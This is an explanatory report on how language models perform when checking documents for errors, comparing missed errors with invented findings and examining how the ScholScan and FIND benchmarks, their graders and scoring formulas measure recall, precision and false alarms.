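# Missed errors and invented errors when language models check documents

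## What are the two ways of failing to find an error in a document?

Error detection means reading a finished document, such as a scientific paper, a company's accounts or a clinical note, and reporting the mistakes in it. Auditors, editors and peer reviewers do this work by hand, and it is slow. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of it. The American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have a partnership to bring reports from Refine.ink, a commercial AI reviewer, into journal submissions (Litvak, 2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*). In this report, a language model that checks documents is called a checker, and each error it reports is called a finding.

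A checker can miss an error in two ways. It can report nothing, which is an omission, or it can report one or more errors but not the real one, which is called hallucination in scoring such tests. In *Not Search, but Scan*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that these two failures made up most of the zero scores on ScholScan, their benchmark (a standard set of test items) of scientific papers. They also found that stronger models had fewer zeros but were more prone to confident hallucination.

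### A question that names nothing

Most tests of how well a model reads a document ask it questions, so the model knows what to look for. In one example that Li and colleagues reproduce from an older benchmark, the model must work out what percentage of the money raised in a company's stock-market flotation went on offering costs, given that those costs were $14,528,328 and each unit sold for $10. It has to find one more number and do a division. Li and colleagues call this searching. In what they call scanning, the model gets the whole paper and has to work out for itself which statements to compare.

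A small example shows the difference. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, built a benchmark called FIND. Its test set has 375 documents, mostly financial and economic, each with one inconsistency inserted by a financial expert. One document is a disclosure to bond investors that includes a school district's enrolment figures. The table below swaps the rows and columns of those figures and adds a last column with the correct sums.

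| School year | Pre-K | K–3 | 4–6 | 7–8 | 9–12 | Printed total | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 180 | 1,507 | 1,174 | 838 | 1,509 | 5,155 | 5,208 |
| 2020–2021 | 176 | 1,431 | 1,103 | 820 | 1,517 | 5,047 | 5,047 |
| 2021–2022 | 204 | 1,419 | 1,114 | 803 | 1,563 | 5,103 | 5,103 |
| 2022–2023 | 201 | 1,400 | 1,131 | 752 | 1,610 | 5,094 | 5,094 |

The total for 2019–2020 is 53 pupils short. If someone asks a model for the district's total enrolment that year, the model reads 5,155 from the cell, a grader marks the answer right, and nobody notices the error. If someone asks whether the 2019–2020 figures add up, the model can find the error with one addition. The checker in FIND is instead told to look for any contradictions or inconsistencies, with the note that "This really could be anything but not grammar." The instructions don't direct it to the table, and bond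 disclosures in FIND average 123,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about the length of a long book. To find this error, the checker has to add up this column, along with every other column that might be wrong.

Some questions fall between searching and scanning. ScholScan's questions usually name a section of the paper and a category of error, as in "Assess the Methods section for Computation & Formulae issues." An earlier draft of that question asked about dimensional mismatches in the description of one model, but the annotators rewrote it because it revealed too much.

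### Four replies to one table

The wrong total is the target error, the error the checker must find to score. A test's answer key is its list of target errors, and here the key has one entry. Four replies cover most of what a checker might do with this table. The last column shows how each reply would count if the district had printed the correct total of 5,208.

| Reply | Table as printed | Table with the total corrected |
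|---|---|---|
| No error | Omission | Correct |
| The 2019–2020 total is wrong | Target error found | False alarm |
| The 2021–2022 total should be 5,113 | Hallucination | False alarm |
| Both totals are wrong | Target error found, with one invented finding | False alarm |

Once the total is corrected, the table is a clean document, meaning one that people believe contains no error of the kind sought. The only right reply is then to report no error, which was the worst reply to the faulty table. A test that contains only faulty documents therefore cannot distinguish a careful checker from one that always reports an error.

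Hallucination in this sense depends on the answer key and does not imply that the findings are false. The sentence above the district's table refers to figures for five school years, but the table as Lovering and colleagues print it has only four. A checker that reported only this mismatch would have missed the target error, and its reply would count as a hallucination even though the mismatch is real. A finding that is not in the answer key is unmatched, and it is invented only if someone checks the document and shows that the claim is false, as with the correct 2021–2022 total that was reported as an error.

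Lovering and colleagues planted one inconsistency in a draft of their own paper and gave the draft to two models. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed the planted error but reported three real ones, including a test set described as having 375 documents in one place and 420 in another. That reply would count as a hallucination if scored against an answer key that lists only the planted error.

A missing-content error is something left out of a document, such as an explanation of how a paper's authors calculated their main measure. Several benchmark papers call this gap an "omission", but in this scheme an omission means that the checker says nothing about an error.

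### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose an auditor gives a checker twenty enrolment tables, ten with one wrong total each and ten with no errors. The checker finds the wrong total in six of the faulty tables, reports nothing for three, and reports only a nonexistent error for one. Recall is the share of target errors that the checker finds, so here it is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The three misses with no report are omissions, and the one with a false report is a hallucination.

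Two of the six successful replies also include a false claim. The checker makes three more false claims about the sound tables, two of them about the same table. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean documents (or passages) in which the checker reports an error, which here is 2 out of 10, or 20 percent. Precision is the share of findings that are real errors. Six of the checker's twelve findings are real, so its precision is 50 percent.

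Precision depends on how common errors are. If the auditor had brought ninety sound tables instead of ten, and the checker had behaved the same way, the false claims about sound tables would have risen from three to 27. Precision would have fallen to 6 in 36, about 17 percent, while recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same. The best results now on record come from *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test on short medical-physics calculations in which five recent models detected at least 96.7 percent of planted errors and raised false alarms on at most 4 percent of correct items. Half of the test items contained an error, but errors are rare in a clinic. If one calculation in a thousand were wrong, a 4 percent false-alarm rate would mean about forty false alarms for every real error.

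Published figures for precision and recall do not always measure the same thing. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, define precision as TP/(TP + FP) and recall as TP/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of findings that match the answer key, FP is the number that do not, and FN is the number of target errors the checker missed. This definition of precision treats every unmatched finding as wrong. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, instead read 316 findings a GPT-5 checker made in published AI papers and judged 263 of them real, a precision of 83.2 percent.

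The term "false-positive rate" needs the same care. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) use it to mean the share of a checker's findings on unaltered papers that are clearly false. Their own system, Skepthical, made 106 findings on fifteen astrophysics papers, and three were clearly false, a rate of 2.8 percent. If those three were in different papers, one paper in five would have had a false alarm.

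Three more terms help explain the counts. The reporting threshold is how sure the checker must be before it reports an error. ScholScan's instruction to "Speak only when sure" is meant to raise it. Discrimination is how well the checker tells faulty text from sound text, whatever its threshold. A checker that objected to all twenty of the auditor's tables would make no omissions, but it would have no discrimination. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the findings that a well-calibrated checker holds with 90 percent confidence, nine in ten are real.

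### Planted and natural errors

Computing recall requires knowing all the errors in a document, and nobody knows that for a real document. Bianchi and colleagues could measure precision by reading the checker's findings, but they needed a second experiment to measure recall. They planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that team members had co-written, and the checker found 60 percent of the planted mistakes. They did not count any mistakes that were already in the papers.

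An experimenter who plants an error knows where it is, can set its difficulty, and has the unaltered copy for comparison. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their planted errors, from a figure whose second decimal differs between abstract and body up to percentages that sum to more than 100. Planting errors can be slow work, though. Each inconsistency in FIND took about two hours to create, annotate and review. For ScholScan, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed many of the errors, and human experts rejected 1,700 of 3,500 candidates. It is also easy to plant errors that are too simple. Litvak, who put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, discarded a first set because the models caught them too readily, and got harder ones only by deleting text as well as altering it.

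Litvak also concedes the main weakness, that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones authors make. The limited evidence suggests that planted errors are easier to find. The most direct comparison comes from a related task, checking a model's answers to database queries. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a scoring system blocked 70 to 90 percent of answers with planted errors of the kinds that only a model could judge, but just 43.7 percent of answers with errors that a model had made on its own. The higher figures overstate how well the system detects errors, since it also blocked a third or more of the unaltered answers. The gap is wider in FIND, where GPT-5 found 64 percent of the planted inconsistencies but 7 percent of those that analysts had come across in a separate set of financial reports. Most of the latter were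 wrong sums in long tables, so difficulty may account for much of the difference.

Natural errors come from documents in which someone has already admitted or pointed out a mistake. Son and colleagues used papers with errors serious enough for a correction or a retraction. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server because of critical errors, and kept 1,225, largely because many withdrawal notices did not say what the error was. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the flawed equations and proofs in the mathematics and computer science papers from Son and colleagues' collection. Such collections have their own bias because they contain only errors that a person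 noticed, while a checker would be most useful for finding the errors that everyone overlooked.

### A second model as grader

A checker writes its findings in free text, so a grader has to decide whether "the first column is 53 short" means the same as the entry in the answer key. When there are thousands of replies, the grader is usually another language model. In FIND, GPT-4.1 gets the document, the key and one finding at a time, and returns either "correct" or "incorrect". On 200 replies, its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would give). A document counts as solved if any of the findings matches the key. The reply that both totals are wrong therefore earns full marks, while silence and the false claim about 2021–2022 both earn zero, so the score shows how often a checker failed but not whether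 it reported nothing or reported a false error.

ScholScan's grader, also GPT-4.1, distinguishes the two failures by recording whether a reply claims any error, whether the target error is among the claims, and how many unrelated errors the reply lists. On 200 replies, the penalty based on the grader's count of unrelated errors correlated at 0.954 with the penalty based on human counts. Neither grader is meant to judge whether an unmatched finding is true, and Son and colleagues say this explicitly about theirs.

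The rule for matching findings to marked errors can change the score considerably. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model looked for marked errors in texts without seeing their source material. The run scored 65 percent when a second model decided whether each finding identified the marked error. It scored 95 percent when a finding counted as soon as its quotations overlapped with the marked passage, because the checker quoted so much. A checker that copied out the whole enrolment table and complained about 2021–2022 could get credit under the overlap rule for the error in 2019–2020.

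### What each failure costs the reader

An omission leaves the reader with nothing to examine. If the checker doesn't mention the bond disclosure, the district's finance officer can discover the failure only by repeating the whole check, which the checker was supposed to make unnecessary. More likely, the officer will assume that the disclosure is sound. Lovering and colleagues warn that documents could become less sound overall if people rely on checkers too much. The risk is greater when a checker is good at one thing and poor at another, a danger that Zubeldia and colleagues call "false confidence". On astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 80 percent of planted numerical errors but under half of the errors in how papers described the work they cited. A reader who has seen it catch numerical errors may well assume that the citations are correct when it reports no problems with them.

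An invented finding is at least visible, and somebody can test it. Lovering and colleagues argue that even a checker with low precision can be worth having, because inconsistencies are often hard to find but easy to verify. Testing a reported error in a column of five numbers takes a few seconds, but testing a claim that step four of a proof fails may take an afternoon. Litvak reports that models run over many papers produce illogical or fake errors that "have to be pushed back on". Son and colleagues advise users to look at precision where false findings would take up much review time or undermine trust in the tool, and at recall where coverage matters most.

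An invented error can also damage the document. An editor who believes the claim about 2021–2022 will change 5,103 to 5,113, and the column will no longer add up. An editor can also introduce an error when the finding is correct. The entries for 2019–2020 sum to 5,208, but the table does not show whether the mistake is in the total or in one of the five entries. Changing the total to 5,208 would make the table consistent, but the new total might be wrong. Lovering and colleagues left error correction out of FIND because choosing the right edit can require a database or the author's own knowledge, and the checker has only the document.

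## How did zero scores split in the ScholScan benchmark?

A short passage in the ScholScan paper reports that stronger models get fewer zero scores but hallucinate more. Li and colleagues presented the benchmark at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models on 1,800 questions about 715 scientific papers, and no model averaged more than about 30 points out of 100. The meaning of the finding depends on where the errors came from, what the models were asked to do and how their replies were scored.

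### The errors and where they came from

The papers come from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and from the journal *Nature Communications*, and 427 of them are in computer science. To plant some of the errors, Li and colleagues gave accepted papers to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it for errors that would be hard to notice. Each error had to consist of several edits, of at most 20 words each, on different pages or in different paragraphs. Every altered sentence had to look plausible by itself, so that a reader would find the error only by comparing passages.

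Gemini received a paper and one of the works it cites, and planted citation errors by altering only the citing paper. In one case, it changed the text to say that an earlier model did about as well as a standard baseline, although the cited paper's results put the model well ahead.

The rest of the errors are natural. Gemini extracted them from public reviews of rejected ICLR submissions, choosing objections that someone could check against the paper. For example, one reviewer noticed that a team had tuned its system on the same people whose recordings made up the test set.

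Two experts reviewed each candidate independently, and a third settled disagreements. The experts discarded 1,700 of the 3,500 candidates and revised 1,541 of the 1,800 they kept, most often to correct the explanation that serves as the answer key. In one discarded candidate, the paper's abstract described an "active-state" protein structure while the rest of the text still described an inactive one. The experts thought this contradiction was too obvious to appear in a real paper.

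Each error belongs to one of nine categories. The table gives an example from each category and the highest average score any model reached in it.

| Category | Example | Best score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Research question and definitions | Three different widths for a gene's "promoter region" | 21.5 |
| Design and identifiability | An experiment that cannot separate two causes, in a paper that names one of them as the mechanism | 34.2 |
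| Sampling and generalizability | Results from one substrain of diabetic mice, extended to all patients | 44.3 |
| Measurement and operationalization | An image's background level taken from its single darkest pixel | 27.6 |
| Data handling and preprocessing | Settings tuned on the test set | 56.6 |
| Computation and formulae | A 200 µL sample, concentrated 200-fold, said to represent 20 mL instead of 40 mL | 13.8 |
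| Inference and conclusions | Data showing that a protein helps to break down a receptor, followed by a proposal to block that protein as therapy | 29.8 |
| Referential and citation alignment | A dose of 1.5 mg/kg in one figure and 15 mg/kg in another | 35.6 |
| Language and expression | One acronym spelled LCSF, LCS-F and LCFS | 8.1 |

### What the models were told

Each model received the whole paper, or both papers for a citation question, as page images or as text extracted by character-recognition software. Nine of the 15 models can read images and took the test both ways, while the other six took it only with text, which makes 24 configurations.

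The instructions describe the model as a "neutral, careful academic reviewer" and tell it not to assume that the paper has errors. It should "Speak only when sure" and report something only if it is confident that it is a real error and "not a mere weakness". A few lines later, the instructions tell it to "Report as many distinct, well-supported errors as you can within scope." If nothing is clear, it must write only "No clear issue relevant to the question."

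These instructions conflict. A model that gives more weight to certainty will report nothing more often, and one that gives more weight to reporting many errors will name more wrong ones, even if the two are equally good at reading papers. Some omissions may also result from following the instructions. For example, one target error is that a paper presents "a new paradigm" for a whole field but tests it on a single task. Many reviewers would call that overselling, but a model that classifies it as a mere weakness should leave it out under these instructions.

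### How a reply earns its score

GPT-4.1, the grader, extracts a few counts from each reply, and a formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

S = D × √(L × R) × P

D is 1 if the reply reports the target error and 0 if it does not. The other terms measure the quality of the answer:

- L rates the evidence. If the error has g true locations, and the reply cites c locations of which h are right, then L = 2h/(c + g) − 0.8 × ((c − h)/c)², or zero if that comes out negative.
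- R rates the reasoning. If the answer key has r steps and the reply covers s of them, then R = (s/r)².
- P is the penalty for n unrelated findings. It is 1 for none, 0.9 for one and 0.81 for two. Beyond two, P = 0.81 × exp(−0.6 × (n − 2)^1.5), which falls very fast.

Suppose an error has three true locations. A reply finds the error, cites four locations, two of them correct, covers two of the three reasoning steps, and adds three unrelated findings. Then L = 4/7 − 0.8 × (2/4)² = 0.371, and R = (2/3)² = 0.444. The square root of their product is 0.406. The penalty is 0.81 × exp(−0.6) = 0.445, so the score is 0.406 × 0.445, or about 0.18. Without the three unrelated findings, the score would be 0.41.

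Because D multiplies everything else, the penalty matters only after a hit. The next table applies the formula to some simple replies.

| Reply to a faulty paper | Score |
|---|---|
| No error | 0 |
| One finding, not the target error | 0 |
| Ten findings, none of them the target error | 0 |
| The target error, with perfect evidence and reasoning | 1 |
| The same, with one unrelated finding | 0.90 |
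| The same, with three unrelated findings | 0.44 |
| The same, with five unrelated findings | 0.04 |
| The target error, with three cited locations of which one is right (out of three true ones) | 0 |

A model scores zero whether it reports no errors or ten errors that don't exist. A model that finds the target error and five other problems scores almost zero, even if all five are real and it was instructed to report as many errors as it could.

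The last row shows that a reply can also score zero when it reports the target error. If it cites three locations and only one is right, L would be 2/6 − 0.8 × (2/3)², which is slightly negative and so counts as zero. The reasoning score, R, can also bring the total to zero. When the answer key is a single chain of steps, the grader counts only the steps that the reply covers in an unbroken run from the first, so a reply that misses the first step gets R = 0, however good the rest is. Li and colleagues write that "most" zeros were omissions or hallucinations, so some may have had these other causes, but they do not say how many.

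D is the product of two indicators, one for whether the reply reports any error and one for whether it reports the target error. One sentence in the published paper instead defines the target indicator as 1 whenever the reply reports any error, so a reply containing only false accusations would count as a detection. But the paper's description of the indicators and the grader's instructions both require the target error. In a version on the project's website, Li and colleagues attach the same sentence to a separate indicator called "HasError", so the published wording is probably an editing slip.

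Guessing can raise a checker's expected score under this formula. Suppose a checker has several candidate errors, each equally likely to be the target, and could support each of them equally well. Naming two doubles the chance of a hit and reduces the score by a tenth, so the expected score is 1.8 times that of a single guess. Naming three is best, at 2.43 times, while naming four drops the figure to 1.78 because the penalty is much larger. Reporting no error scores zero, since every scored question has a target error. The grader's instructions cover papers without an error, but Li and colleagues report no results on such papers, so there is no false-alarm rate. The models did not see the formula, so it cannot explain why they reported errors or didn't, but a high score on ScholScan is still not evidence that a model refrains from guessing.

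Li and colleagues tested how far the scores depend on the grader. On 200 replies, overall scores based on human counts correlated at 0.841 with scores based on GPT-4.1's counts. They also tried two other graders, neither of which changed the order of the six proprietary models on text. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, gave higher scores, such as 35.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on text, against 30.3 in the main results. The paper doesn't report separately how often humans and GPT-4.1 agreed on whether a reply had found the target error, the decision that separates a hit from a hallucination.

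### Which models did best

These are the average scores out of 100. A dash means that the model did not take the test with page images.

| Model | Page images | Extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.6 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| Grok 4 | 4.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | – | 17.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 11.4 |
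| gpt-oss-120b | – | 7.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 5.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | – | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Gemini's score of 30.3 means that it found at least 30 percent of the errors, because no reply can score more than 1 and every miss scores 0. It probably found considerably more, but lost points for giving incomplete evidence or reporting other findings alongside. All 15 models came out in 2025, and newer ones have since replaced the best of them.

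Gemini 2.5 Pro also proposed the errors that it later had to find. This may have helped it, since a model might more easily notice the kinds of error it would think of. The scores don't show whether it helped, because Gemini led on text while GPT-5 led on images, and Li and colleagues do not report planted and natural errors separately.

Models trained to reason at length before answering scored higher than the most similar models without that training. Qwen3 Thinking scored 17.4 against 1.7 for Qwen3 Instruct, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 11.4 against 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The gap was much smaller between ByteDance's two Doubao models, which scored 15.3 and 13.9 on text and 10.2 and 9.9 on images. Reasoning was not enough by itself for a high score, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also a reasoning model, scored only 7.3.

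Text input usually produced higher scores than images, by an average of 4.8 points across the nine models tested with both. Li and colleagues say computation and formulae are an exception, because character recognition garbles equations and tables. GPT-5's scores in that category fit this exception, at 13.8 with images and 4.7 with text. But Gemini scored higher with text (10.3) than with images (4.6), as did Grok 4 and Mistral Small 3.1.

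### Finding the right pages was only part of the problem

The usual remedy for long documents is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks out the passages that best match the question and the model reads only those. This works well when the question names its subject. One target error in ScholScan concerns calcein, a fluorescent dye that marks growing bone. The researchers had applied it at an interval of one day, which is too short to measure the rate of growth. A question about problems with "short-interval calcein labeling" would help the search program find the faulty passage. But the ScholScan question is "Assess the Methods section for Measurement & Operationalization issues", which shares almost no words with that passage.

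Li and colleagues tried eight retrieval methods. On text, Qwen3 Thinking scored 17.4 with the whole paper, 16.7 with BM25, an old method that ranks passages by shared keywords, and between 6.8 and 16.6 with three methods based on neural networks. On images, Llama 4 Maverick scored 7.0 with the whole paper and no more than 1.2 with any of three retrieval methods. Even the best retrieval method found less than half of the relevant evidence in its top five results.

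One system did improve on the image score: VRAG-RL, which alternates between searching and reasoning, reached 10.9. But it runs on its own small model, so comparing it with Llama 4 does not isolate the effect of retrieval.

A more informative test left out the search program and gave the models only the pages that contained the evidence. Qwen3 Thinking rose from 17.4 to 24.5, still less than Gemini scored with the whole paper, while Llama 4 fell slightly, from 7.0 to 6.5. On computation errors, having the right pages raised Qwen3 Thinking's score from 5.6 to only 7.4. The gains should have been much larger if these models had failed mainly because they could not find the right pages. Even when given the pages with the contradiction, they often did not recognise it or could not explain it well enough to score.

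GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also went through up to eight times more evidence than the answer key required and took 3.5 times more reasoning steps, and still failed often. Answers in the key average 2.11 evidence locations and 3.48 reasoning steps. Some of the extra work is unavoidable, because a checker that doesn't know where the error is has to examine many sound passages, and it may see an error in any of them that isn't there.

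Scores fell steadily as the chain of reasoning in the answer key grew longer, while the number of evidence locations had less effect. The scoring formula may account for part of the decline, because a reply gets no credit for anything after the first gap in its reasoning, and a longer chain has more places where a gap can occur.

### Silence and hallucination

Li and colleagues attribute most zero scores to models that reported nothing or were "overwhelmed by hallucinations" and missed the target error. They write that the stronger models usually had fewer zeros but were "more prone to overconfident hallucinations."

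The evidence is a bar chart of omissions and hallucinations, with no numbers given in a table or in the text. The chart covers six of the 24 configurations: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick with both kinds of input, and the two Qwen3 models. It leaves out GPT-5, which had the best score on images. A statement about stronger models in general therefore rests on four models. The closest comparison is between the two Qwen3 models, which have the same design and size but differ in whether they were trained to reason at length. Any difference in how they fail may come from that training rather than from overall strength.

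The counts in the chart add up to 4,241. If the chart covers all 1,800 questions, the six configurations gave 10,800 replies, and 39 percent of them were omissions or hallucinations. The other 61 percent would then have found the target error, apart from any that the grader misread. Since the six configurations averaged 12.4 points overall, these remaining replies would have averaged about 20. Poor evidence, incomplete reasoning and unrelated findings would therefore account for more of the lost points than omissions and hallucinations combined. A detection rate of 61 percent is surprisingly high for a group that includes Qwen3 Instruct, which averaged 1.7 points, so the chart may cover only some of the questions.

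One of the paper's robustness tests indirectly shows how freely the models reported errors. Li and colleagues recalculated the scores with 0.95 in place of 0.9 in the penalty for unrelated findings. This leaves the score of a hit with no unrelated findings unchanged, but raises it by 5.6 percent for a hit with one and by 11.4 percent for a hit with two or more. On text, GPT-5's average rose by about 5 percent, Gemini's by 4 percent and Grok 4's by 3 percent. GPT-5's hits therefore came with nearly one unrelated finding each on average, and Grok 4's with about half as many, counting at most two per reply. Gemini falls in between, although it had the highest score of the three. So among these three strong models, a higher score did not always go with more unrelated findings. The calculation covers only replies that found the target error, so it doesn't measure hallucinations, which are replies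 that missed it.

### A larger share of fewer failures

"More prone" can mean that hallucinations made up a larger share of the stronger models' zero scores, or that those models produced a larger number of hallucinations. Li and colleagues say they analysed the number of zero scores and the "proportion" of the two failures, which suggests a larger share. In their conference slides, they write more broadly that "Strong models exhibit more overconfidence and hallucination", which sounds like a larger number, though that does not follow from a larger share.

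The next table uses made-up figures to show the difference. Each model answers 1,000 questions about faulty papers, and every reply that is not an omission or a hallucination finds the target error.

| | Weak model | Strong model A | Strong model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 600 | 160 | 100 |
| Hallucinations | 300 | 240 | 400 |
| Target error found | 100 | 600 | 500 |
| Hallucinations as a share of zero scores | 33% | 60% | 80% |
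| Hallucinations as a share of all replies | 30% | 24% | 40% |
| Hallucinations as a share of replies that report an error | 75% | 29% | 44% |

Both strong models have fewer zeros than the weak one, and hallucinations make up a larger share of those zeros. Model A hallucinates less often than the weak model, 240 times against 300, and its share of hallucinations is higher only because its omissions fell much further. Model B hallucinates more often than the weak model, 400 times.

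Hallucinations make up a larger share of zero scores whenever omissions fall proportionally faster than hallucinations. Some rise in that share is likely if weak models fail mainly by reporting nothing, because a model that seldom reports errors has few chances to report a wrong one. Li and colleagues say that most models failed to detect any issue in many papers, and that this was worst among open-source models, which include most of the low scorers.

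The bottom row of the table may matter most to someone who uses a checker. When the weak model reports an error, it misses the target three times in four. Model B misses it less than half the time, even though it produces more hallucinations in total. A user who switched from the weak model to model B would see more bad reports but have better reason to take any one report seriously.

The word "overconfident" goes beyond what Li and colleagues measured. They did not ask the models how sure they were or compare confidence with accuracy. A wrong finding could reflect misplaced confidence, since the instructions were to speak only when sure, but it could also come from a model that ignored this line and listed its three best guesses.

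The label "hallucinations" is also uncertain, because nobody checked whether the unmatched findings were true. The answer key lists one error per question, and a submission that ICLR rejected may well contain others.

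## Are findings outside the answer key really invented?

Many findings outside the answer key are real errors. *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), published by Kensho, the S&P Global company where Lovering works, describes how the team behind FIND discovered this by accident. At first the models seemed to be missing the inconsistencies that experts had planted. When the team read the replies, they saw that many findings described mistakes that were already in the source documents. Financial experts then graded GPT-5's findings, which gives a rare measure of how often findings outside an answer key are true.

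### Recall on 375 documents

FIND's test documents come from five sources: reports by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, S&P Global's presale reports on bonds, companies' quarterly filings (Form 10-Q), disclosures to investors in municipal bonds, and non-fiction books. The median document has about 60 pages, or 35,000 tokens, and a quarter have about 130 pages or more. The experts deliberately varied the errors, which could involve numbers, wording, or the structure of the document, such as a reference to the wrong page or figure. The conflicting passages could be close together or far apart.

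The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each model found.

| Model | Labor statistics | Presale reports | Form 10-Q | Bond disclosures | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 83 | 84 | 60 | 63 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85 | 72 | 69 | 49 | 61 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 67 | 73 | 43 | 52 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 71 | 61 | 40 | 45 | 61 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80 | 53 | 47 | 37 | 39 | 51 |
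| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 48 | 36 | 25 | 31 | 43 |

GPT-5 was the best model in the original study, and Kensho later added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 scored 5 points higher than GPT-5 on the labor statistics, where there was little room to improve, and 17 points higher on the bond disclosures, where it still missed four in ten errors.

Length probably explains part of the difference between sources. Lovering and colleagues found that scores dropped on sources whose documents tend to be longer or more complicated, and Kensho reports a negative correlation between length and performance. Some of this may be because models didn't always receive the passage with the error. According to a late draft of the paper, up to 83 of 420 documents had to be cut short, depending on the model.

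The models also did worse on structural errors and on errors whose evidence came late in the document. Bianchi and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they planted mistakes in AI papers. Their GPT-5 checker found 66.7 percent of the mistakes in formulas but only 53.8 percent of the wrong cross-references. A wrong figure number is easy to check once someone suspects it, but the sentence containing it looks normal.

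Every model in the original study missed the planted error in 78 of FIND's documents, about a fifth of the test set. Pooling all the models' findings would therefore have caught at most 79 percent of the errors, barely more than GPT-5.5 later found alone.

### What the experts made of GPT-5's findings

GPT-5 reported an average of 2.6 inconsistencies per document. Each document has only one planted error, so more than half of the findings would be unmatched even if GPT-5 caught every planted error. Lovering and colleagues had experts grade GPT-5's findings by hand for 25 documents from each source. The experts judged 52.5 percent of the findings to be real inconsistencies and 66.6 percent to be useful. The useful findings include what Kensho calls near-inconsistencies, such as an ambiguous statement that may contradict another, depending on facts outside the document. Of all the findings,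 14 percent were useful but not real inconsistencies, and 33 percent were neither.

The published accounts differ on which findings the experts graded. Kensho says they graded findings that did not match the planted errors. Lovering's web page gives 53 percent as the share that did match, which is very unlikely to be right because, at 2.6 findings per document, it would mean almost 1.4 matches in a document with one planted error. It is also possible that the experts graded all the findings, matched and unmatched.

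The estimate of how many unmatched findings were real depends on this choice. The next table shows the calculation for the average document under Kensho's description and under the third possibility, assuming that GPT-5's recall of 64 percent also held for the graded documents.

| Findings per document | Experts graded only unmatched findings | Experts graded all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the planted error | 0.64 | 0.64 |
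| Real but not in the answer key | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| Not a real inconsistency | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| Share of unmatched findings that were real | 53% | 37% |

Kensho also reports that GPT-5 found about one previously undiscovered inconsistency per financial document, which fits the middle column better. In both columns, scoring against the answer key alone would have counted about three-quarters of GPT-5's findings as wrong, but the true share was between 36 and 47 percent.

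The checker did better on research papers. GPT-5 made 196 findings on 50 preprints, and Lovering and colleagues judged 136 of them (69 percent) to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. The share rose above 90 percent when near-inconsistencies were included. However, the benchmark's builders graded these findings themselves, while financial experts graded the findings on financial documents, so a more lenient standard could explain some of the difference.

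### Experts often disagreed

The experts' first verdicts on GPT-5's findings matched poorly, with Cohen's kappas of 0.31 and 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If each expert had called half of the findings real, these kappas would mean that they agreed on about 65 and 69 percent of them, compared with 50 percent by chance. They would have disagreed on about one finding in three. The experts had to settle these differences to reach a single verdict on each finding.

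GPT-4.1 and a human grader had agreed far better, with a kappa of 0.96, on whether a finding matched the answer key. That question is easier because both graders have the correct answer and only need to recognise it in other words. Different graders can therefore reproduce scores based on an answer key, but this is partly because the key leaves out the harder question of whether an unlisted finding is true.

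Medical texts raise the same difficulty. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), GPT-5 and human annotators looked for factual errors in sections of medical text, and 834 sections were then judged again. The annotators had disagreed with one another on 402 of these, and only GPT-5 had reported an error in another 389. Most of the 834 turned out to contain an error, so individual annotators had missed many errors. The result is weaker evidence about GPT-5, because the other 445 sections could have made up the majority even if all 389 of its lone reports were false.

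### Mistakes in published AI papers

Bianchi and colleagues obtained the highest share of confirmed findings, 83.2 percent of 316. They randomly chose 60 papers in which their checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, and divided them among team members for grading. On average, the graders confirmed 4.4 findings per paper and rejected 0.9.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but some were not. One published theorem concerned a method that turns a graph (a set of points, some joined by arrows) into a numerical summary. According to the theorem, different graphs always get different summaries under certain conditions. GPT-5 flagged a step in the proof, and the human grader then showed that the theorem itself was false.

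The counterexample uses two graphs, each with two unconnected points. The points are numbered 0 and 2 in one graph, and 1 and 3 in the other. The method swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, then pools the old and new numbers. Both graphs end up with 0, 1, 2 and 3, so they have the same summary. Nobody had planted this error, so an answer key of planted errors would have counted the finding as wrong.

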